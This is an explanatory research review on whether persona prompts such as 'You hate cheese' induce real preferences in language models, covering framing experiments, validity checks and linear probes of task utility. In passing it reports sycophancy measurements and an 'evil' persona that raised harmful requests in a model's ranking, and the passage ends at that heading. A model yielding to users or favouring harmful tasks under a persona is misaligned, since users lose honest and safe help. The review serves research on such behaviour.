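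One kind of rewriting, value-tinted narration, presents a scenario in terms of a particular value without naming it. For example, a post with a harmful ideology can be described as "a post unsafe for people", to emphasize protecting others, or as a contested idea that opens a debate, to emphasize free expression. A second kind changes whether the consequences seem to come soon or much later. A third makes the wording more vivid, for example by describing censoring a post as "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped, with the figure for the matching paraphrases in brackets.

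| Rewriting | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time horizon | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vividness | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Value-tinted narration flipped about twice as many decisions as paraphrase did. Vivid wording flipped no more decisions than paraphrase in any of the three models, but it still had some effect, because its flips more often came with a large change in the model's probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, vivid wording flipped 9.2% of decisions with each option's probability moving by at least 15 percentage points, compared with 1.0% for paraphrase. In the other two models, the difference was two or three percentage points.

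The experiment by Hwang and colleagues does not support the conclusion that value-laden persona prompts should induce stronger preferences than experiential ones. The rewritten text describes a situation, whereas a persona prompt describes the model. Vividness is also a poor stand-in for felt experience, since a sentence can be vivid without mentioning how anyone feels. The two treatments were also unequal. For the value-tinted version, Hwang and colleagues rewrote the whole scenario to favour the option that the model had previously rejected, whereas for the vivid version they changed only the wording of that option. The value-tinted version had a larger effect, possibly because the intervention was larger.

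The bracketed figures matter more for studying induced preferences. Paraphrases with no intended slant flipped between 11% and 23% of decisions on average. An experimenter who wrote one persona sentence and one value sentence about cheese could easily find such a difference and mistake it for an effect of framing.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares role-play with prompts that do not ask the model to be anyone. The study put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values, to four models for 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt told the model which country the user came from, one told it to answer as a person from that country, and one asked it to predict how people there would answer. A fourth version changed only the language. Asking for a prediction moved the models' answers furthest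 towards the real survey answers in three of the four models, while role-play and adapting to the user had weaker or less stable effects.

The result suggests that a model can predict what a group of people would say and still fail to say it when told to be one of them. If so, an identity may induce a weak preference even when the model can work out what the identity implies. But the study measured agreement with human answers, not the size of the change, and according to the abstract, some large shifts went in the wrong direction. The 21,008 responses also amount to exactly one for each combination of model, question, country and prompt. The averages may be reliable, but the data can't show how much any single answer would have varied on a second attempt.

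Persona prompts also had a more limited effect than two other methods in a Federal Reserve Board study of economic choices. Palmer (2025) reports that most of the models tested preferred equal splits in versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another. Removing the social context from the description reliably moved the models towards keeping more money, and so did control vectors, which steer a model by adding a direction to its activations.

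The paper describes the models' choices with a standard formula for inequality aversion, due to the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For two players, it is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j, 0),$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two payoffs, $\alpha$ is the dislike of having less than the other player and $\beta$ is the dislike of having more. Consider a dictator who keeps at least half of $10. Each extra dollar kept adds 1 to the first term, but it widens the gap by two dollars and so costs $2\beta$. An equal split is therefore best whenever $\beta$ is above 0.5. A prompt that lowered $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.6 would have changed the preference considerably without altering the split. A limited effect on choices can thus hide a larger effect on what lies behind them, although it is not clear that this happened here.

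A persona prompt may not induce the preference that it names. In *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?*, a model chose moves in 199 chess positions under a neutral prompt and three personas. The aggressive persona chose the same move as the neutral prompt 26.0% of the time, the defensive persona 17.0%, and a beginner persona that cares mainly about capturing pieces 29.5%. The aggressive persona scored highest on a measure of attack, but the personas did not reliably play in the style that their names suggest.

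Even the low rates of agreement need to be compared with how often the neutral prompt would produce the same answer if run twice. About 800 calls over four prompts and about 200 positions allow only one answer per prompt for each position, so this rate is unknown. If it is only 30%, the personas changed little, but if it is 95%, they changed a lot.

### More words and more resistance

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give direct evidence that the amount of description matters. In one test, they added statements about a persona to the system prompt and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the model's answers to questions about personality, politics, ethics and risk moved in the intended direction. Going from one statement to five raised the score from 0.60 to 0.85 for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.76 to 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.82 to 0.93 for Olmo-3.1-32B.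 All five models in the study improved.

These figures measure stated preferences, so they may not carry over to choices between tasks. They are still a strong reason not to compare "You hate cheese" with a paragraph about Damien Kross and attribute the difference to framing. A persona tends to come with a biography, which takes more words than a simple liking, so an experimenter who writes each framing in its most natural form will probably give the persona version an advantage.

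The same study shows that the strength of a prompt depends on what the model would otherwise do. When told to play a student who struggles with mathematics, Qwen-2.5-14B still answered 91% of the problems correctly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43% under the same kind of prompt and Olmo-3.1-32B 19%. Dong and colleagues attribute such failures to adopt a persona to post-training, which makes the helpful Assistant hard to displace. If they are right, a sentence that easily induces a taste for cheese might do little to induce a preference for something the developers trained the model to avoid.

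Their remedy is a way to make a fixed wording stronger. At each step, they compute the model's scores for the next token twice, once with the persona prompt ($z^{\text{sys}}$) and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" ($z^{\text{def}}$). They then choose the token from

$$\text{softmax}\left(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\right),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one for inequality. At 0 the model behaves as it normally would under the persona prompt, and higher values exaggerate whatever the prompt changed. Suppose that a model choosing between two tasks picks the cheese task half the time by default and 80% of the time after "You like cheese". Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would raise the rate to 94%, and setting it to 2 would raise it to 98.5%.

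With $\alpha$ at 2, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-14B as a struggling student fell from 91% to 11%. As an unwanted side effect, the same model's accuracy as a highly proficient student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%. With one persona statement, the method raised the score of Qwen-2.5-7B on the earlier test from 0.60 to 0.73, a smaller increase than the four extra statements produced.

An experimenter could use the method to measure the gap between two framings by how much amplification closes it. For example, a value-laden sentence might need an $\alpha$ of 1 to produce the same shift as an unamplified persona sentence.

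### A fair test of the framings

A test of the framings would have to hold constant everything else that affects the strength of a prompt. Four wordings (the three framings and the bare reference), eight subjects, a favourable and an unfavourable version of each, and three paraphrases of every version make

$$4 \times 8 \times 2 \times 3 = 192$$

prompts. The eight subjects could be those that Gilg and colleagues used for their simple topic prompts. The default Assistant probably has no strong view of most of them, so there should be room for movement in both directions.

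The prompts should have the same length and appear in the same place in the message. "You like cheese" is shorter than any natural sentence about what working on cheese feels like, so the experimenter would have to lengthen it without adding an identity, a feeling or a reason, for example to "You like cheese, and you have liked it for a long time." No prompt should mention choosing between tasks, which excludes sentences like those in the last column of the table of characters.

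Matching intensity is harder. "You adore cheese" is plainly stronger than "You like cheese", but it isn't obvious whether being a cheese lover is stronger than thinking that cheese deserves serious attention. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment could rate how much each sentence implies that someone would want to deal with the subject, and the experimenter could revise the sentences until the average ratings agree. But a framing may work because it conveys a stronger wish, and matching would then remove part of the effect. A second round with mild, moderate and strong versions of every prompt would help, because the experimenter could compare how the effect of each framing grows with intensity, but it would increase the number of prompts to 576.

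The score for each prompt is the change in the utility of targeted tasks minus the change for off-target tasks:

$$S = d\left[(\bar\mu_T^{\text{prompt}} - \bar\mu_T^{\text{default}}) - (\bar\mu_O^{\text{prompt}} - \bar\mu_O^{\text{default}})\right].$$

Here $\bar\mu_T$ and $\bar\mu_O$ are the average utilities of the targeted and off-target tasks, and $d$ is 1 for a favourable prompt and −1 for an unfavourable one. A positive score therefore means that preferences moved in the intended direction. Suppose cheese tasks lead off-target tasks by 0.2 by default. If a persona prompt raises the lead to 1.1, its score is 0.9. If the unfavourable version puts cheese tasks 0.5 behind, its score is 0.7.

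Unlike a correlation with the default utilities, this score doesn't depend on the share of targeted tasks in the pool, and adding a constant to every utility doesn't change it. It does depend on the unit of utility, which is the amount of randomness in the model's choices. If a long or odd prompt made the model choose more erratically, every gap between utilities would shrink, and the prompt would seem weaker than it was. Dividing by the spread of the off-target utilities under the same prompt would correct for this, provided the prompt hadn't changed the off-target preferences themselves.

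Some off-target tasks overlap with the target subject. A cooking task is a poor control for a prompt about cheese, because a cheese lover may well enjoy it. Reporting cooking separately from the main score would show how far each framing's effect spreads. For example, a persona framing might have a broader effect than the bare reference but not a stronger one, if it raises the preference for cheese tasks no more than the reference does but also raises it for cooking, wine and travel tasks.

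The experiment compares each of a subject's six targeted tasks with 20 off-target tasks in both orders, which takes 240 choices per prompt and a moderate total of 46,080. If the tasks are evenly matched and the off-target utilities are already known, the standard error of the average targeted utility under a single prompt is about 0.08. The default measurement adds some uncertainty to every score, but this uncertainty cancels out when the experimenter compares two framings of the same subject.

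The number of subjects limits the test more than the number of choices does. A framing might work for cheese but not for astronomy, and thousands more trials on cheese would not reveal this. The right comparison is therefore to measure the difference between two framings for each subject and check whether it is consistent across all eight. If these differences had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for their average would extend about 0.25 either side, or ten percentage points near an even choice. Detecting a smaller difference between framings would require more subjects.

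The experimenter should report results for favourable and unfavourable prompts separately as well as combined, because a framing could induce dislikes well but likes poorly. The three paraphrases show how much the scores vary when the framing stays the same. If two persona sentences about cheese differ from each other as much as they differ from the value-laden ones, the framing matters less than the wording within it. The experimenter should also repeat the test on several models, given how differently the Qwen, Llama and Olmo models responded to the same instruction to be bad at mathematics.

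## Does an induced preference hold when the question or the context changes?

Suppose a model is given the prompt "You hate cheese" and then picks a poem over an essay about cheese. This single choice is weak evidence that the prompt induced a dislike, and even a hundred similar choices could depend on the pairwise format, the wording of the question or the position of the prompt just before the tasks. If the model reliably avoids cheese, it should still do so when these things change.

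Psychologists judge a measurement of this kind by its convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree. After the prompt "You hate cheese", the model should pick tasks about cheese less often, rate them lower and mention cheese less when it can write about any food. Discriminant validity means that measures of unrelated things don't change. The model should still make the same choice between a sonnet and a tax question, and still say that Gouda comes from the Netherlands. A prompt that made the model dislike all food would lower every measure of cheese, so those measures would agree, but it would also lower the ratings of bread.

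Two measures can't agree perfectly if each is noisy. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are their reliabilities (how well each correlates with a repetition of itself), the correlation between them is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, even two measures of exactly the same preference would correlate at only 0.85.

Most research on whether different measures of a model's preferences agree has studied default preferences, which the model shows without a persona prompt. This research shows which measures are likely to disagree, but induced preferences could behave differently. A prompt that states a preference bluntly might make the measures agree more closely than they do for any default preference, because it makes the expected answer obvious whatever the question.

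### Stated principles and actual decisions

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compare stated with revealed preferences. They wrote 23 questions of principle and paired each with several concrete decisions. One question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, the model controls a self-driving car and can save five pedestrians by swerving into one other person or, in a second version, two.

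The researchers asked each question of principle in ten paraphrased forms and recorded how often the model favoured a given principle. The deviation is the difference between this share and the share of decisions that followed the same principle. For example, a model that endorsed a principle nine times in ten but followed it in half of its decisions would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reached the maximum of 1, which means its decisions always contradicted its stated principle.

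Not all of this deviation is inconsistency. Someone can accept one death to prevent five and still refuse to accept two. Another question asks whether people in general put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the matching scenario tells the model it is Peter and asks which of two women he likes. An opinion about people in general need not predict Peter's taste. Chance also adds to the deviation, because an absolute difference can't be negative. If a model followed a principle half the time in both settings, chance alone would produce an average deviation of about 0.22 with ten answers and five decisions.

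These are default preferences, except in a few assigned roles such as Peter's. The two measures of an induced preference should therefore match in content. A researcher who offers the model tasks about cheese, for example, should ask how much it would like to do such tasks, not whether cheese is a good thing.

### Ratings, choices and free text

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) also tested default preferences. It used the same 5,144 situations for 35 configurations of open-weight models, where a configuration is a model together with its prompt format and settings. The situations came from four collections and included everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. Each model rated the proposed responses one at a time on a six-step scale, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote a short answer without seeing the proposals.

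To check whether ratings predicted choices, the researchers gave one point when a model chose the response it had rated higher, none when it chose the other, and half a point when the ratings were tied. Random choices would score 0.5 on average. Among the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the median score was 0.73, and all 17 scored above chance in every collection. Ten met all the criteria for statistical significance and consistency the researchers had set in advance.

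Free-text answers agreed less with ratings and choices than those two measures agreed with each other. The researchers used automatic scorers to turn each kind of answer into a ranking of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, rejected it in all eight comparisons that included it, and then wrote an answer about legal options and safety.

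The figures for free text are provisional because the main scorer detected no value in almost half of the free answers, and no configuration met the required coverage in all four collections. A low correlation may therefore be due to the scorer as much as the model. *GYROval* (2026) also excluded proprietary frontier models because it analysed internal activations, which requires access to the weights.

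A model's questionnaire answers can differ even more sharply from the text it is likely to generate. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models two questionnaires on values and two on personality. They then computed each model's probability of generating each of 520 ready-made replies to real users' queries. An earlier study with human participants had established which values and traits the replies expressed. Rankings from the two values questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.74, and those from the two personality questionnaires at 0.77. Rankings from the generation probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only about 0.3 for values and between 0.11 and 0.26 for personality.

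Song and colleagues think that questionnaire items reveal what they measure, so a model can recognise the trait and give the answer that its training favours. In support, they found that models scored questionnaire items on the same value similarly, whereas replies expressing the same value varied almost as widely in probability as replies expressing different values. But the second finding could also mean that generation probability is a poor measure of values. A reply's probability depends on its length and style, which could swamp any effect of the value it expresses. If a values questionnaire has a reliability of 0.74, noise alone would explain a correlation of 0.31 only if the generation scores had a reliability of about 0.13. A figure that low is possible, given how little the replies on each value had in common.

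Researchers can avoid this problem with an induced preference by computing the probability of the same replies with and without a persona prompt. The replies' length and style then affect both results about equally. Song and colleagues also tested personas, such as an elderly or a right-wing person. The questionnaire scores moved towards those of real people in these groups, but the changes in generation probability were inconsistent across models and personas. The gap between questionnaires and generated text therefore seems to exist for induced traits too.

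The format of the answer can also affect choices between tasks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, without persona prompts, compared pairs from a list of twelve tasks, either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. The format did not change which tasks each model favoured over doing nothing, but it sometimes substantially changed the strength of the preference. One reason is that in free text both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disfavoured, which left little data on those tasks. A character such as Damien Kross could likewise seem to have weaker preferences in a format that permits refusal than in one that forbids it.

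### Do instructed traits change self-descriptions more than behaviour?

A persona prompt may change what a model reports about itself without much changing its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this with personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. To measure sycophancy, they had a model answer a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with an opposing opinion from the user and recorded whether the model changed its answer. A prompt for an agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95, with $p < 0.001$). Its effect on sycophancy was 0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero ($p = 0.67$).

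Default traits were no better at predicting behaviour. Only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that research on humans predicts, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Persona prompts may still change behaviour despite these results. The prompt described an agreeable character but did not mention giving way to users. Studies of people link the two, but an agreeable character could politely keep its opinion. The cheese experiment by Gilg and colleagues is a more direct test because its tasks are about the subject named in the prompt, and the choices did change. An induced preference may therefore affect behaviour close to the prompt's wording but not behaviour that researchers can link to it only through human psychology.

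Two measures of behaviour can also disagree. The Damien Kross prompt moved harmful requests up Gemma-3-27B's ranking but did not make the model comply with them. A model can prefer one request to another and still refuse both, so a high utility for harmful tasks does not mean the model will carry them out.

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) examined how well induced traits hold across formats. They gave five models personas that specified a mood, an occupation, a personality or a political stance, and collected survey answers, essays, social media posts and chat replies. GPT-4o judged which traits the open-ended texts expressed. The researchers measured consistency by entropy, which is 0 if every response expresses the same trait and 1 if the responses are evenly divided. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average entropy was 0.07 for mood, 0.23 for occupation,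 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. With two possible traits, an entropy of 0.40 corresponds to a split of about 92% to 8%.

Political personas were less consistent partly because some questions, such as what music the persona likes, gave them little reason to express a political view. Testing whether an induced taste for cheese carries over to a new format likewise requires questions where that taste could show. The models also had trouble maintaining some personality traits, such as antagonism and carelessness, which Reusens and colleagues attribute to a bias towards socially desirable answers.

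The same experiment shows why discriminant validity needs a baseline. When Llama-3.3-70B had an occupational persona, the entropy for its mood was 0.05, lower than the entropy for its occupation. The persona may also have induced a mood, or the default Assistant may have much the same mood in every text. Reusens and colleagues think both stereotypes and the models' defaults contribute. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare these texts with ones written without a persona prompt.

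### Small changes to the question

The wording of a question can affect the answer even when the format stays the same. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models without persona prompts to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities, using 50 near-identical versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Some preferences were robust on average; each of five models, for example, chose the larger number in 70% to 79% of comparisons. Others appeared under some wordings and disappeared under others. Sometimes the likely reason was clear, since asking which item the model would "select first" might favour names early in the alphabet, but more often the researchers could see no reason for the difference.

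In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, four large models' default rankings of films were stable across paraphrases, with average correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. When the question was about recommending films to a general audience, the correlations with the original rankings fell to between 0.26 and 0.31. This drop may be appropriate, because a model's preferences can differ from what it would recommend to the public, just as a person who hates cheese could sensibly recommend a cheese shop to someone else. A measure that gave the same ranking for both questions would have poor discriminant validity.

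A model's default choice between two baby names may be especially easy to change because the model has little reason to favour either. The persona prompt "You adore cheese" supplies a reason, so the preference it induces could be more stable, but this needs to be tested with paraphrases of both the question and the persona prompt. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) argues that a model's inconsistency matters most if it exceeds that of the people whose judgements the model stands in for. An induced taste for cheese has no such human counterpart, so the natural comparison is how much the model's choices vary across the same wordings of the question without the persona prompt.

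### The surrounding task

A model usually chooses between two options as part of a larger task, such as writing a news article or a video script. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the surrounding task changes a model's default preferences. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script and a neutral condition that contained only the question. They named the context in one line before the options and, in another line after the options, asked the model to reason within that context before answering.

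In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context also produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the temperature. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual significance threshold, so temperature had no clear effect. The differences between contexts were also systematic, with all five models ranking countries in the Global South higher than their own average in the vlog context and lower in the neutral one.

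A second experiment used 50 outcomes of the kind Mazeika and colleagues had studied. The rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, because saving a life ranks above receiving money in almost every context. Yet 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also divided the utility of one outcome by that of another to obtain an exchange rate, such as the amount of money equivalent to a life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. These ratios need a zero point, and the researchers used the outcome "no change". If an outcome's utility is close to zero, a small error can change the ratio enormously, so the most extreme shifts they report, of 100 times or more, deserve less weight than the median.

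Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the neutral condition is one context among others. They could not tell whether a context changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants to read. The vlog context resembles a persona prompt because the model must speak in the first person as the presenter.

For induced preferences, the important question is whether the effect of the persona prompt survives a change of context, and the default choices can shift without affecting it. If $p_c$ is the rate at which the model picks a cheese task over a given rival in context $c$, the effect of the prompts in units of utility is

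$$E_c = \Phi^{-1}(p_c^{\text{adore}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_c^{\text{hate}}).$$

Suppose the model picks cheese 70% and 20% of the time under the two prompts in the neutral condition, and 55% and 10% of the time in a news article. It picks cheese less often in the article under both prompts, perhaps because cheese seems a frivolous subject for news, but $E_c$ is about 1.4 in both contexts. The findings of Trhlik and colleagues are therefore a reason to measure both prompts in every context, but they don't show whether $E_c$ would change.

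### Does the preference last through a conversation?

The effect of a persona prompt could fade as a conversation grows longer, but the studies above cover only the first few turns. Reusens and colleagues had a second model respond to the persona's reply, and the persona then replied again. They found that the additional context made the personas more consistent, so there was no sign of fading, but two replies are too few to show what would happen after fifty.

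Gilg and colleagues moved the Damien Kross prompt into an earlier message, had the assistant reply "Understood.", and only then presented the two tasks. Pushing the model's activations towards one task and away from the other still controlled its choices, with the rate of choosing a task ranging from 10% to 90%, compared with 6% to 94% when the persona prompt and the tasks were in the same message. However, this kind of intervention also controls the default Assistant's choices, so the result doesn't show how much of the character's own preference remained after the extra turn.

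A preference can also appear to last because the model repeats itself. Gu and colleagues warn that a model that answers a question of principle tends to stay consistent with that answer when it makes a related decision in the same chat. Chetvergov and colleagues found that all 17 eligible configurations preferred their own earlier answer to the proposed ones, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a model has already picked cheese ten times in a conversation, its eleventh choice may depend more on those ten choices than on the persona prompt.

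### A procedure for validating an induced preference

To show that "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese" induce real preferences, a researcher could combine these lessons in eight checks. It is best to decide beforehand what counts as a pass. Chetvergov and colleagues, for example, required at least 80% usable answers in every collection and an overall effect that kept its direction when they left out any one collection. A test of induced preferences could use subjects such as cheese, astronomy and gardening in place of the collections.

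1. Manipulation check. In a separate conversation with the same persona prompt, ask the model how it feels about cheese. If the answer doesn't match the prompt, the model may have rejected the character or may deny having tastes at all, and a null result on later checks would be hard to interpret. A matching answer shows only that the model can repeat what it has read.
2. Off-target check. Have the model choose between pairs of tasks that have nothing to do with cheese, and compare the results with two runs without a persona prompt. If the choices differ more than those two runs do from each other, the prompt has changed something broader than the taste for cheese, or has made the model more erratic.
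3. Reversed sign. Measure both prompts against the default. If both make the model pick cheese more often, it is responding to the mention of cheese and not to the attitude. If only one has an effect, rule out a ceiling or floor on the choice rate before concluding that the model can acquire a liking but not a dislike.
4. Graded intensity. Use a series such as "You quite like cheese", "You like cheese a lot" and "You adore cheese", with rivals that leave room for the rate to rise. If the mildest version has the full effect, the model may be treating any liking as an order to pick cheese. The effect would then be real, but its size would not measure the strength of a preference.
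5. Paraphrases. Combine five wordings of each persona prompt with five of the question. An effect that ranges from 1.1 to 1.7 across the 25 combinations belongs to the preference described. One that ranges from −0.2 to 3 depends on particular phrases, and a different researcher could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.
6. New task formats. Let the model choose the subject of a news article, plan a week of blog posts or pick from a list of ten tasks, and measure both prompts each time. If the effect is confined to pairs labelled A and B, the prompt has changed how the model answers one kind of question. Before accepting this explanation, check that the new format gave cheese a fair chance to come up.
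7. A second measure. Collect ratings, and also count how often cheese appears when the model can write about anything. Ratings that change without any change in choices suggest a new self-description and little else, as with the agreeable persona of Han and colleagues. If choices change and ratings don't, the model may have learned in training to rate all tasks politely. Free text is the more demanding test because the question contains no hint of what the researcher is measuring.
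8. Persistence over turns. Insert 1, 5, 20 or 50 turns of conversation on other subjects between the persona prompt and the choice. Use a fresh conversation for every choice, so that the model can't copy its earlier answers, and run the same conversations without the persona prompt as a control. If $E_c$ falls from 1.4 to 0.7 after 20 turns, the preference has lost half its strength. It was still a preference at the start, but results from single messages would not apply to long conversations.

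## Does an instructed preference change how the model represents a task?

The prompt "You hate cheese" could make a model avoid cheese tasks in two ways. The model might represent an essay about cheese as it did before and apply the instruction only when it picks a task. Or the instruction might change how the model represents the essay, so that the activations already mark it as something to avoid. Both could lead to the same choices, so researchers have to examine the activations to tell which is happening.

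The second possibility requires an evaluative representation ("this is good") as well as a descriptive one ("this is about cheese"). Gilg and colleagues set three conditions for calling a representation evaluative. Changing it should change what the model chooses, it should differ for the same task when the model's preferences differ, and it should have a consistent meaning across things as different as a poem and a proof.

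A representation can predict a model's preferences without encoding how much the model values a task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives the example of a system that represents "this action leads to food". This representation would correlate well with how much the system values each action, but it only describes a consequence. Once the system has had enough to eat, the action still leads to food but is worth less. Similarly, the instruction "You hate cheese" makes writing an essay about cheese less valuable to the model without changing the essay's topic.

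### Training the probe without a persona prompt

Gemma-3-27B processes each token through 62 successive layers, and after each layer the token has 5,376 activations. Gilg and colleagues gave the model one task at a time, with no persona prompt and no rival task, and recorded the activations at the token that closes the user's message. By then the model has processed the whole task but has not begun to reply. The probe predicts the task's utility from these activations:

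$$\hat\mu = w \cdot x + b.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ contains one weight for each of them, and $b$ is a constant. The direction of $w$ is the preference vector. Moving the activations in this direction raises the predicted utility fastest.

The researchers fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks. With more weights than tasks, an ordinary linear fit could reproduce every utility exactly by exploiting accidents of the sample, and it would then predict new tasks badly. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimises

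$$\sum_i (\mu_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a stronger penalty. Gilg and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using another 1,000 tasks. Its exact value hardly mattered, since the correlation on these tasks stayed between 0.862 and 0.870 as $\alpha$ went from 1,000 to about 21,500.

The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B on a final 1,000 tasks, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. Repeated measurements of the utilities correlate at only 0.94, so even a perfect predictor for Gemma would reach about 0.97.

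A probe could do well on this test by learning which topics the model likes. To check for this, the researchers divided the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. When mathematics was left out, for example, the probe could not rely on having learned that the model likes mathematics. The correlation fell only to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

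### Could a description of the task do as well?

Some descriptive features, such as length, difficulty and harmfulness, apply to every topic, so a probe that detects only these features could still succeed on a new topic. To estimate how well such features alone predict the utilities, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts a text into a list of numbers summarising its content. This probe has no access to Gemma's activations, so any advantage of the main probe must come from something in Gemma that the encoder's summary lacks.

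*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* first used a small encoder as its baseline, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. A reader objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters was not a fair baseline and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is hundreds of times larger. Oscar Gilg, replying as gilg_oscar, agreed and reported that the larger encoder nearly matched the pre-trained version of Gemma, which had reached 0.63. Most of the original gap between the probe and the small encoder therefore arose because the encoder was weak.

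Gilg and colleagues later adopted the larger encoder as their baseline. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both outperformed it, by a wider margin on unseen topics. But this could still be because the models describe the tasks better. For example, a 27-billion-parameter model may represent the difficulty of a mathematics problem more accurately than an 8-billion-parameter encoder. The baseline is also not purely descriptive, because the researchers trained it on the utilities and it may have learned to use evaluative features in ordinary language. They acknowledge this and treat it as a strong but imperfect descriptive baseline.

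Simple features can predict much of utility. Probes trained on Gemma's second layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached a correlation of about 0.6. Accuracy on default preferences is therefore weak evidence that a probe is evaluative, and most of the evidence comes from tests that change the preference.

### The same task under a different instruction

For these tests, Gilg and colleagues kept the probe's weights fixed and placed a persona prompt before the task. If $x_0$ stands for the activations without the prompt and $x_P$ for those with it, the change in the predicted utility is

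$$\Delta\hat\mu = w \cdot (x_P - x_0).$$

After prompts such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese", the change in the probe's output, $\Delta\hat\mu$, correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model picked the task, across the targeted tasks. The result held for both Gemma and Qwen. A probe that responded only to the task's content would show no change.

This correlation is less demanding than it looks, because half of the prompts induce a liking and half a dislike. Suppose that every prompt shifts both measures by $a$ in the right direction, and that each measure also contains independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The correlation is then

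$$r = \frac{1}{1 + (s/a)^2},$$

which equals 0.95 when the noise is about 23% of the shift. A probe could therefore reach 0.95 by registering only whether a task had become more or less attractive, without tracking how much. Across all tasks, including the off-target ones, the correlation in the earlier write-up was 0.65. Most off-target tasks presumably shifted very little, so noise made up more of the variation.

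Refitting the utilities is a harder test because the probe has to predict a whole ranking. The simple topic prompts left almost nothing of the default ranking, so a probe that reproduced it would have failed. The probe predicted the new utilities at 0.63 and picked the preferred task in 66% of pairs, compared with 0.86 and 77% without a prompt. It followed much of the change in preferences, but its predictions became clearly less accurate.

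The probe might be responding to the prompt's tone instead of the preference. The activations at the end of the message depend on everything before them, including the persona prompt, and a text with "hate" in it is more negative than one with "adore". A probe that responded to tone would score cheese tasks lower after "You hate cheese", but it would also score gardening tasks lower. The prompts that pair a like with a dislike are a better control, because "You love cheese; you find math tedious" and its opposite have roughly the same overall tone. Under these prompts, the change in the probe's score still correlated with the change in choices at 0.88. When the prompt was only "You hate cheese" and the task was a math problem about cheese, the correlation was 0.86.

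In the biography experiment, where a single sentence expresses the like or dislike, Gilg and colleagues compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. On Gemma, the target task ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons, where chance would produce about one. The earlier write-up reports the same count, with the target second to a similar task in the other four. On Qwen, the target ranked first in 26 of 28, and both misses involved the same competition mathematics problem.

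Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe should not respond to a change in one sentence out of ten, which seems too strong, since a description of the whole message would include that sentence. Such a probe could detect that the biography and the task are both about TED talks. But both versions mention TED talks, so the overlap cannot explain why the score is higher in one than in the other. The remaining possibility is that the model represents something like "the prompt is positive about this task's subject". This would still describe the text, but it would change with the induced preference. A text encoder that processes the whole conversation could also represent it, so the encoder is a useful comparison when there is a persona prompt.

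### The evil persona and harmful requests

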